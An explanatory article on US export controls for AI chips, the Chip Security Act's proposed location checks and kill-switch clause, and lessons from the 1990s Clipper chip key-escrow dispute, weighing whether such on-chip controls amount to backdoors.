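# AI chip controls and the encryption wars: are location checks, usage reports and remote off-switches backdoors?

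## AI chips, export controls and the Chip Security Act

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw video-game images. GPUs suit AI because they carry out thousands of simple multiplications at once. A single AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the companies with the largest models run hundreds of thousands of them in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips.

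The US government restricts who may buy the most powerful AI chips, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Lawmakers and researchers have therefore proposed controls that would remain in place after a chip is sold. These might verify the chip's location, report how much work it does, or shut it down when someone misuses it. Nvidia and other opponents call such controls backdoors, meaning ways into or around a system's protections that the owner does not control. They point to the Clipper chip, a 1990s telephone encryption chip with a built-in way for US agencies to listen in. Supporters reply that checking a chip's location gives nobody access to anything on it. Whether the term "backdoor" fits depends largely on the control. The one closest to becoming law is in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress.

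### Why the United States restricts AI chips

The Commerce Department has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips count as advanced using a score called "total processing performance". Under its October 2023 rule, the score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips that score 4,800 or more face the strictest controls. Nvidia's H100, used for many of the large models of 2023 and 2024, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, does about 660 trillion, so it scores 660 × 8, or roughly 5,300. The strictest controls can therefore cover gaming cards too, which matters for the reach of the Chip Security Act.

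Supporters of the controls give two reasons for them. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, wanted confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military, and argued that AI already shapes battlefields and decisions about nuclear weapons. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, spoke more broadly of denying adversaries access to computing power, a goal that covers any Chinese laboratory, military or civilian. Because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, it is hard to write a rule that restricts military use without also restricting civilian use.

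The United States restricts AI chip exports to China but has approved some sales. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best at the time, to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China.

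Chinese developers could also legally rent time on restricted chips in data centres outside China, without having any chips shipped to them. Commerce issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) gives 19 November as its effective date. A location check would not catch this use, because the chip stays in its licensed location.

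### How diversion works

Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export licence does not allow. In the basic scheme, a company in Singapore or Malaysia, for example, orders servers full of AI chips and declares that it will use them in its own data centre. The company may be a shell that exists only to place the order, or a real operator that buys more than it needs. The servers arrive at the declared address, so the paperwork is accurate up to this point. Then the buyer or a freight agent re-exports them to China under another description. The American exporter has no routine way of noticing, and BIS finds out only if it sends someone to look or receives a tip.

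Physical inspections can also fail. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, recounts allegations that smugglers set out dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to loosen labels and move them. This might well have fooled an inspector who counted the boxes and read the labels. The article also mentions a March 2026 case in which the Justice Department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $170 million, to China. That is about $283,000 per chip, which is closer to the price of a complete eight-chip server than of one chip, so more than 600 processors may have been involved.

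Some of the accused work within the industry. That month prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's processors, for allegedly diverting them to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it had smuggled some of them to China, according to the Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, an administrative step that requires no court verdict and bars exporters from shipping them controlled goods without a special licence.

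The total number of smuggled chips is much harder to establish, because nobody counts them and any total has to be inferred from court cases, trade data and resellers' advertisements. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The width of that range matters as much as the median, and the estimate is dated because chips, prices and enforcement have all changed since. The later prosecutions put values on individual schemes and do not add up to a new total. The 880,000 chips that Commerce approved for lawful sale to Chinese buyers are about six times the 2024 median, though the two figures mix chips of different power.

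### Three kinds of control, and how a chip identifies itself

Location verification means checking that a chip is in or near the place where it is authorised to be. In the most commonly proposed version, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply, because a distant chip cannot reply as fast as a nearby one.

A chip with usage reporting measures and discloses information about the work it does, such as the amount of computation. A regulator could use these reports to spot a very large undeclared training run.

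Remote disablement, popularly called a kill switch, means stopping or slowing a chip from afar. Someone can do this by sending a command or by issuing a temporary licence and not renewing it.

None of these is much use unless the remote party knows which chip it is communicating with. Otherwise a smuggler could ship the real chip to China and leave a cheap computer behind to answer in its place. The standard solution is a root of trust, a protected part of the chip where the manufacturer stores a secret key. The manufacturer also keeps a record of the matching public key. Software running on the chip can use the root of trust to sign messages with the secret key, but it cannot read the key.

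The root of trust makes possible what engineers call remote attestation, a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and state to a distant party. Suppose that a server wants to check a chip whose secret key is *k* and whose public key is *K*. The server picks a large random number, *r*, and sends it. The root of trust computes a short fingerprint, *h*, of the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), and then signs the two values together:

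*s* = Sign(*k*; *r*, *h*)

The chip sends back *h* and *s*. The server uses *K* to check the signature, which only the holder of *k* could have made, and then compares *h* with a list of approved firmware versions. If someone has altered the firmware, the fingerprint will not match. The random number prevents replays. If a smuggler recorded last week's answer and sent it again, the server would reject it because the signature would be over last week's *r*.

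A good reply establishes that this particular chip, running this particular firmware, answered after the server sent its question. Nothing in *s* depends on where the chip is, so location verification also has to use the timing of the reply. All of this depends on *k* staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer from any computer.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists seven cosponsors, and the eight members are split evenly between the parties. A draft replacement followed in July 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a reworked text on 26 March 2026, and on 28 June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules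 Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to a larger bill as a new section. Most of the changes loosened the original bill.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty for exported chips | Location verification, within 180 days | A mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, within one year, as far as practicable | The same, within one year, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
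| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory under a rule due within one year | The rule may make them compulsory |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Imposing what the study favours | Commerce must | Commerce may | Commerce may |
| Central record of chips' locations and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

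The May 2025 text of the *Chip Security Act* defined the products it covered by their export classification numbers, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Those categories included the strongest gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090. The June 2026 amendment starts from much the same categories but removes anything that its maker did not design or market for data centres. This excludes high-end gaming cards, even if a buyer installs a thousand of them in racks. The amendment also excludes central processing units, most network switches and every chip inside the United States.

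A larger change concerns what the chip, or its owner, must do. The original bill required mechanisms "that implement location verification". The June amendment requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce names. This requirement is narrower, so a company might only have to show that a chip is not in China, without showing which building in Malaysia it is in.

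The June amendment lists what counts as a chip security mechanism. One option is a periodic on-site audit or inventory. Another is a periodic attestation that every chip is accounted for, made by an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable. A third is ping-based location verification, which uses secure software or firmware and a trusted landmark server. Commerce may also accept other methods, or combinations of methods, that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

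In the bill, "attestation" means a company's statement about its own inventory, not the signed reply of a root of trust. A company that makes such a statement must show that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre abroad could probably meet that condition, and its chips would then never have to send a signal.

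Because in-person inspections can satisfy the bill, it does not by itself require a tracker in every exported chip. But Commerce, not the buyer, chooses the mechanism, and it may set different requirements for different regions and parties depending on the risk of diversion. It could accept a company's assurance in Norway, for example, and require location pings in Malaysia. The industry has objected most to the pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls them the toughest option, and reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the bill's tracking mandates in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it.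 They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

The audits also have a weakness. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal training, objects to the word "periodic" in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Inspections on a known schedule give a dishonest owner time to hide violations, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for that reason. The story of the dummy servers suggests that she is right to worry. The bill would neither prevent Commerce from ordering surprise visits nor require it to.

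The deadlines have also slipped. Under the June amendment, Commerce would begin an assessment on the day the bill became law and report to Congress on its proposed mechanisms within 210 days. Draft regulations would follow within 270 days of enactment, and the final rule and the duty itself would take effect within a year. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, exporters would have to comply by about the end of 2027. The mechanisms must also rely on techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, so the first round could not include any that were still experimental. The drafters also weakened the main duty between March and June. In the committee text that Rehman quotes, it applied "to the maximum extent practicable". In June it applied only as far as it matched the recommendations in Commerce's own report, which gives Commerce considerable influence over what the law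 requires of it.

The bill is vague about who would hold the resulting data. Commerce may keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, but does not have to. Rehman thinks the bill should require these records because they could later help verify a treaty. The bill also does not say whether the chipmaker, the exporter, a contractor or the government would run the landmark servers or store their logs. The June amendment leaves the regulations to set out how the parties share information securely, including in countries that require data to stay within their borders.

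The power to demand information, however, has grown. In May 2025 it applied only to companies with an export licence or similar authorisation. By June 2026 it applied to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing a covered chip bound for a foreign country. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee text, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), treats the duty in that text to answer Commerce's requests as a new mandate on private firms, but one that would cost them little because they would already have the information. CBO expects BIS to need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. So few extra staff for such a large trade suggests that companies would do most of the checking themselves.

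The duty to report diversion has changed substantially between versions of the bill. The original required licence holders to inform BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. A company that never looked would have had little to report. The March 2026 text instead required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had diverted a chip, after a reasonable time to check and repair the mechanism. Companies would then have to report a missing confirmation even without evidence of diversion. That would be far more useful to investigators, but also much more of a nuisance for a data centre with a faulty network. The June version says only that the final rule "may include" this duty, so Commerce could drop it.

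The last provision is the study of further mechanisms, which gave opponents of the original bill the most to object to. The May 2025 text would have required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", a form of usage reporting, and methods "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would include remote disablement. If Commerce judged a mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years. Although the first bill focused on location, it could therefore have led to mandatory usage reporting and remote disablement.

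Neither phrase is in the June 2026 amendment, whose study concentrates on preventing tampering and detecting diversion. Commerce may decide whether to act on the findings. But it may still study "any other method" it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and it may impose requirements based on what it finds as late as four years after enactment. The study must also examine whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities into the chips, a requirement that has been in the bill from the start.

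The June amendment would also let Commerce waive any or all of the requirements if the mechanisms would unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security interests, and leave a problem with rival foreign chips that the department's other export powers had failed to fix. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### The clause on kill switches

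The bill of May 2025 had no clause about kill switches. One appeared two months later in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which is a complete replacement text. The clause was still there in June 2026. It is a rule of construction, an instruction about how to read the rest of a law. The June version begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", followed by a list. The first item is to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered product, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. Geofencing here would mean that a chip stops working, or works less well, outside a permitted area.

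The clause neither requires nor bans such features. Under it, nobody may read the Act as *directing* the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch, but the Secretary is not forbidden to require one. The clause puts no restriction on manufacturers, so Nvidia could build a kill switch into its next chip without violating it. It also leaves intact the powers Commerce has from elsewhere. Another item on the same list preserves the department's enforcement authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the general law on export licences. The clause does not settle whether that law would let Commerce make a kill switch a condition of a licence.

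It is less clear how the clause affects the bill's own optional powers. After its study, Commerce "may" require enhanced mechanisms. The better view seems to be that these could not include a kill switch, because one could reasonably take the clause as a sign that Congress wanted this programme to locate chips, not disable them. On a strictly literal reading, the Secretary could still choose a kill switch at that stage, because the Act would permit that choice without directing it. But that reading would give the clause almost no effect, since no other part of the June text directs anyone to require a kill switch, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives each provision some effect. A court might still not accept this argument, whereas a plain prohibition would have settled the matter.

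The wording around the kill switch also changed. In July 2025 the clause covered mechanisms that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of the chip. The June 2026 version added the word "meaningfully", so a small loss of security no longer counts. A second item in the July version stated that the bill did not direct Commerce to mandate a "hardware-based" location mechanism. In June that became a mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". A ping that relies on a secret key already inside the chip is arguably hardware-based but requires no physical change, so the later wording leaves room for it.

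### Where the bill stands

FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, a bill-tracking page, records the March committee vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. The bill's supporters then looked for a larger bill to attach it to and chose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. A news report of 15 July, which Senator Jim Banks' office reposted as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act, despite significant opposition from the technology industry.

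The Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate by Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location within 180 days of the law's enactment. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security if they learned that chips had been diverted or tampered with.

On 4 December 2026 Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved including the Chip Security Act in the final defence package the day before. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed. Her sources said that the Act and two companion bills on chip exports had undergone "minimal changes", and she described a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is consistent with the options in the June amendment. The kill-switch clause therefore probably survives,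 but the negotiators had not yet released the package, and changing a single verb in that clause would change its meaning. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*, published in Mint, described a potential showdown between him and Congress over the chip measures.

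## The Clipper chip and the lessons of the encryption fights

The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls, but government agencies kept a copy of each chip's key and could use it to listen in when the law allowed. Cryptographers call this key escrow, because third parties hold the keys. It is one form of exceptional access, a built-in means for a government to read encrypted data under legal authority. Hardly anyone outside the government bought a Clipper phone, and by about 2000 the government had given up on key escrow.

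### Why the government proposed it

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and base and encrypted calls to anyone with a similar box. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published government cipher. Matt Blaze was then a young cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. He recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use the boxes to defeat wiretaps, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and eavesdropping agency, hurriedly drew up an alternative, the Clipper chip. AT&T agreed to replace DES with the new chip, and in return the government promised to buy many of the boxes at over $1,000 each.

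Officials believed they had three options, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They could do nothing and lose wiretaps as encryption spread, promote weak encryption that would leave businesses and citizens exposed to anyone who could break it, or offer strong encryption with escrowed keys. They chose escrow, hoping that a good escrowed product would reduce demand for products without it.

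The scheme was voluntary. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) directed the Attorney General to "request" that manufacturers install the chip, and promised that police access to the keys would "not be concealed from the American public". The accompanying press statement stressed that the chip gave the police no new power to wiretap. In February 1994 the Commerce Department adopted the technology as a federal standard, but even federal agencies did not have to use it.

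If a backdoor has to be secret, Clipper did not have one, because the White House announced the government's access in a press release. Blaze still calls that access a back door. The public knew it existed, but a phone's owner would not have known when agents were using it.

### How Clipper worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, against 56 bits for DES, according to *Key Escrowing Today* (1994) by Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and Miles Smid, who managed the escrow programme. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper who tried them all would have had 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many to try.

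Skipjack was classified because anyone who knew how it worked could have built a device with the strong cipher but without the escrow. Rather than publish it, the government invited a few outside cryptographers, including Denning, to examine it. They found no significant risk that it contained a trapdoor or would be broken by any known attack. The National Research Council noted that their time and resources had been limited, and other cryptographers could not check the result.

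The factory programmed three permanent values into each chip: a 32-bit serial number, *N*; an 80-bit unit key, *U*, which was different for every chip; and an 80-bit family key, *F*, which was the same for all of them. For each call, the two phones set up a new 80-bit session key, *S*, which encrypted the conversation in both directions. The unit key was used only to protect a copy of the session key that the government could recover.

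No single agency was supposed to hold a unit key. When the factory programmed a chip, its equipment also produced two components, *C*₁ and *C*₂, such that

*U* = *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Suppose a unit key were only four bits long, 1011, and the first component were the random number 0110. The second would then be 1101. Someone who stole only the first component would learn nothing about the key, because each of the sixteen possible unit keys would still be equally likely. One component went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury. Both agencies stored their components encrypted on floppy disks in safes.

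Investigators could use the escrowed keys only if they knew which chip had made a call. To let them identify it, each Clipper chip sent a three-part, 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, with every encrypted call.

| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Lets anyone who has the unit key recover the session key |
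| Serial number | 32 bits | Shows which chip made the field |
| Authenticator, *A* | 16 bits | Guards the field against tampering |

The chip then encrypted all three parts together with the family key. If E(*k*; *x*) means "*x* encrypted with key *k*", the field was

LEAF = E(*F*; E(*U*; *S*), *N*, *A*)

A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid field, so two users could not avoid the field by agreeing to leave it out.

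Investigators who came across a Clipper call on a lawful wiretap would have worked through the encryption from the outside in:

1. They would record the call and feed it into a special decryption machine, which held the family key. The machine would open the outer layer of the field and display the serial number.
2. They would send the serial number to both escrow agents and certify that they had legal authority for the wiretap, normally a court order. A government lawyer would also have to confirm this.
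3. Officers from each escrow agent would look up that chip's component and bring it on a disk.
4. The machine would combine the two components into the unit key, use that to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.
5. When the authorisation ran out, the investigators would erase the unit key and send each escrow agent a confirmation.

Both speakers used the same session key, so one phone's unit key was enough to hear both sides of the call. The programme's designers wanted an automated version to do all this within two hours of the request.

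The design exposed more than a single wiretap required. The unit key was permanent, so investigators who obtained it for one case could technically decrypt any call they had recorded from that phone, including calls made before or after the dates in the court order. Only the erasure rule and the audit records guarded against this. The serial number had even less protection. Anyone with the family key could read it without asking the escrow agents and learn which device had made a call, though not what anyone had said.

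### How few people bought it, and how it ended

The government asked for comments on the standard in July 1993, and nearly all the responses from industry and individuals were hostile. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counts 298 of these responses, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the total partly reflects its campaign. Still, 15 of the 22 industry organisations that commented objected to the secret cipher, and seven federal bodies were among those who complained that the government had not explained how the escrow system would work.

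In 1994 Blaze found that users could defeat the government's access while still using Clipper's strong encryption. NIST pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that his techniques did not weaken users' privacy and were too slow for ordinary phone calls. It added that government researchers had known that a determined user could get around the access feature and had accepted this as a trade-off. Anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap, NIST said, would more likely buy a different device or add a second layer of encryption. That was probably true, but in saying so NIST conceded one of the critics' main points, that careful criminals would not rely on Clipper.

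By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 TSD-3600s, according to the National Research Council, and not all of them contained a Clipper chip. Government customers bought most of the Clipper-only units. Other models used AT&T's own ciphers, with no escrow. Most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note on the product's history. NIST had expected the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Even if all 15,000 units had contained the chip, the running cost would have been more than $1,000 per phone per year, roughly the price of the phone itself.

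The government later proposed other versions of the Clipper scheme, usually called "key recovery", in which private companies could hold the keys. The main incentive it offered was easier export, which the White House (1994) had already promised for products containing the escrow chip. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules on encryption, so it could no longer use that incentive.

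Blaze thinks that key escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found. A growing database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target, and Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. To find the decisive cause, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. They considered the spread of free encryption software, court challenges to the export rules, and the lack of support in Congress, but concluded that the most important factor was industry's argument that key escrow would hold back the growth of American technology companies abroad. Interviews 25 years later are weak evidence about motives, and the researchers acknowledge that former officials and activists may have wanted to defend their records. Still, the conclusion fits the outcome, since the government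 changed course during an internet boom that American companies were leading.

### The experts' case against exceptional access

Eleven cryptographers and security engineers made the fullest technical case in May 1997. They included Blaze, Whitfield Diffie (a co-inventor of public-key cryptography) and Ronald Rivest (a co-inventor of its best-known system). *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) set aside whether governments ought to have access and examined what providing it would require. Its criticism was meant to apply to any scheme that lets a third party covertly read encrypted data and requires someone to protect a highly sensitive key, or collection of keys, for a long time.

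"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" first addressed the claim that businesses wanted key recovery anyway. A company does want a spare key to its stored files, in case an employee leaves or forgets a password. It has no use for a spare key to a phone call, because the caller can redial if the key fails. The government wanted access to both, within two hours, at any time of day and without the owner's knowledge. The paper argued that these extra demands created most of the danger. Secrecy meant that the key's owner, the person most likely to notice misuse, would not know about the access. The two-hour deadline left little time to check whether a request was genuine, and requests might come from more than 17,000 American law-enforcement agencies.

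Splitting each key between two agents, as Clipper did, reduces the risk of theft. The authors agreed but thought it at least doubled the agents' costs, and someone still had to reassemble the key quickly whenever the police asked. They also worried about insiders, because technical barriers work least well against people whose jobs require access.

Key recovery also destroys forward secrecy. In a system with forward secrecy, the two ends of a call create a temporary key and delete it when the call ends. A thief who breaks in later cannot decrypt earlier calls, because the keys no longer exist. A government that wants to read those calls needs some means of recovering the keys, and a thief could steal that too. Careful engineering cannot remove this conflict, which makes it the strongest part of the argument.

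The dispute revived in 2014 and 2015, when James Comey, the director of the FBI, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, called for access to encrypted phones and messages. All eleven people who wrote the 1997 report responded, with four new colleagues, in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They repeated their points about forward secrecy and about stores of keys that would attract attackers. They added that many systems now used the same temporary key to hide a message and to prove who had sent it, so anyone given that key could forge messages as well as read them. They also thought complexity had become a much bigger problem, because exceptional access would now involve hundreds of thousands of software developers instead of a few telephone companies.

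They considered jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle. If the United States could demand access to a messaging app, so could Britain and China, and no one had proposed a way to decide which governments qualified. A company would have to build access for all of them or withdraw from some markets.

Some claims in "Keys Under Doormats" are more speculative. The paper doubts, for example, that companies like Facebook and Twitter would exist if every application of the 1990s had needed certification for government access, but nobody can test this. It also complains that there was no detailed proposal to analyse, so its analysis rests on guesses about what the police would ask for. A narrower scheme than the one it considers might carry smaller risks.

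### The government's reply

The government's case began with the value of wiretaps. Denning and Smid wrote that court-authorised interception had been essential in investigating organised crime, drug trafficking, public corruption and terrorism. A judge who finds good reason to authorise a wiretap expects the police to be able to carry it out, but encryption can prevent them. Comey rejected the word "backdoor" and preferred "front door", by which he meant access with clear rules, openly built in and subject to court orders. The experts of 2015 said that they took no issue with lawful surveillance orders that respected human rights.

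The designers had also tried to guard against abuse. The people who programmed the chips could not act as escrow agents, the escrow agents could not decrypt calls, and the police could not obtain a key without both agents. This was far more protection than an ordinary phone call had in 1993, when anyone who could attach a wire to the line could listen. For someone who would otherwise have used no encryption, Clipper would have kept out everyone except the government, which could already tap the line. Clipper looks much worse for someone who could have bought the original AT&T box, which had no escrow.

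The forecasts of what would happen without key escrow have held up less well. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years the police might understand no more than 40% of their wiretaps, and perhaps none. The 2015 experts replied that surveillance had become more effective. Blaze cites the official count for 2010, when investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and got the evidence every time. They had found other ways to get it, often through the computers on which people read their messages. But these figures predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps and leave out locked phones, which were a large part of Comey's complaint. They show that the FBI was wrong about the 1990s, but not whether it was wrong in 2014.

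### Five lessons

The critics' arguments and Clipper's history suggest five lessons for anyone who wants to build a control into a chip. Some are based on past failures and others mostly on predictions.

1. A mechanism that serves one party can expose what users meant to keep private. Clipper's design demonstrates this, because every call carried a copy of its own session key. Any actual harm remained a prediction: as of September 1994 the escrow agents had not released a single working key component. The lesson also depends on what kind of key is at stake. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues contrasted key escrow with certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for identities online. If thieves steal an authority's secret key they can forge identities, but they cannot read its users' messages, because the authority never had the keys to them. The root of trust in an AI chip also proves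 identity, so a leak of its secret key would not by itself reveal a customer's data.

2. Access built for one party can be used by others. This was a prediction in 1997. By 2015 Abelson and colleagues could point to real cases in telephone networks, including one in which unknown intruders used a Greek operator's interception features to tap the prime minister. For wiretapping systems the lesson therefore rests on demonstrated failures. For escrowed keys it is still a prediction, because nobody has run such a system on a large scale.

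3. Secret or complex designs hide flaws. Blaze's discovery is a demonstrated failure, and it occurred in a system designed by what may have been the world's most capable cryptographic agency. The flaw lay in the escrow machinery, while Skipjack, the part that outside experts had vouched for, was unaffected. It also harmed the government's access and left users' privacy intact, so it is better evidence that such controls can fail than that they endanger their users. Publishing a design does not guarantee that someone will find its flaws, either. Heartbleed, a simple programming error in widely used open-source encryption software, went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of websites vulnerable to data theft. Complexity may thus be a bigger problem than secrecy.

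4. Limited mandates grow. Clipper supports this one least, because it never became a mandate. The fear was reasonable, however. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals asked NIST for guarantees that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that the administration had promised not to propose such a law, but in April 1993 the White House had declined to rule one out. Jarvis and Martin also quote a classified FBI report from 1992 that argued for prohibiting encryption the police could not break in real time. The government's ambitions did expand, from telephones in 1993 to a "worldwide key management infrastructure" in the Commerce Department's regulations of 1996. Congress passed none of the bills that would have promoted key escrow. For Clipper, then, the lesson is a prediction that did not come true, and the better tests are mandates that governments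 actually imposed, such as the American wiretapping law of 1994 and Britain's order to Apple.

5. Buyers and developers go elsewhere. Buyers certainly avoided Clipper, and they had alternatives. One was Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, which spread around the world despite the export rules. By 1997 more than 800 encryption products were on sale or freely available worldwide. But escrow was not the only thing wrong with Clipper phones. They cost over $1,000, and AT&T sold few encrypted phones of any kind, including those without escrow. The larger claim, that foreign customers would abandon American technology if the government insisted on key escrow, was a prediction. It may have decided the outcome, but nobody found out whether it was correct, because the government dropped the policy first.

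## The chipmakers' case that on-chip controls are backdoors

Nvidia made its main argument against on-chip controls in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by David Reber, then its chief security officer. Congress and the White House had proposed location checks for exported chips (Taipei Times, 2025), and Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors. Trade associations and a cybersecurity policy group made related arguments that year. Nvidia has since released software that can estimate where its chips are, and in November 2026 it announced that some foreign customers would have to use it.

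### Nvidia's post of August 2025

Reber points out that GPUs are in MRI machines, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars and game consoles as well as data centres, so an attack on them could do damage far outside the AI industry. He objects to built-in controls that could "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent".

Reber writes that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". A hidden way in is a vulnerability no matter who put it there, because an attacker who finds it can use it too. He compares such backdoors to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in 2018 that let programs read memory that should have been off limits to them. Governments and companies rushed to deal with those flaws, and he thinks governments should not now ask companies to create new ones.

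The Chip Security Act would be a public law that any buyer could read, so it does not propose a secret backdoor, which few people would defend. Reber's own example of a backdoor, the Clipper chip, was also publicly known. If he is right to call Clipper a backdoor, then a mechanism can be one even when everyone knows about it, and what matters is who controls it.

Reber's argument about single points of failure is better. Security engineers practise "defence in depth", which means layering safeguards so that an attacker who breaks one still faces the others. A kill switch works against this because it has to override whatever else the chip is doing. If a million chips obey a stop command signed with one secret key, someone who steals the key and can get a command to the chips can stop them all. A hospital that owns ten of them would be exposed however good its own security is. If the switch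 is part of the silicon, the hospital cannot remove it and Nvidia may not be able to repair it with an update. Reber compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

This objection to remote off-switches would hold even if the government announced the switch openly and used it only for good reasons. It does not apply to location checks, in which a chip signs a reply to a timed message but does not have to obey any command to stop. Someone who stole the chip's key could lie about where the chip was, which would hurt export enforcement, but could not use the key to turn off an MRI machine.

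Reber cites Clipper as proof that built-in access fails. He is right that the scheme would have created a central target and that it put buyers off. He is less accurate about the flaw, which he says could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. The flaw Blaze found defeated the government's access but did not expose anyone's calls.

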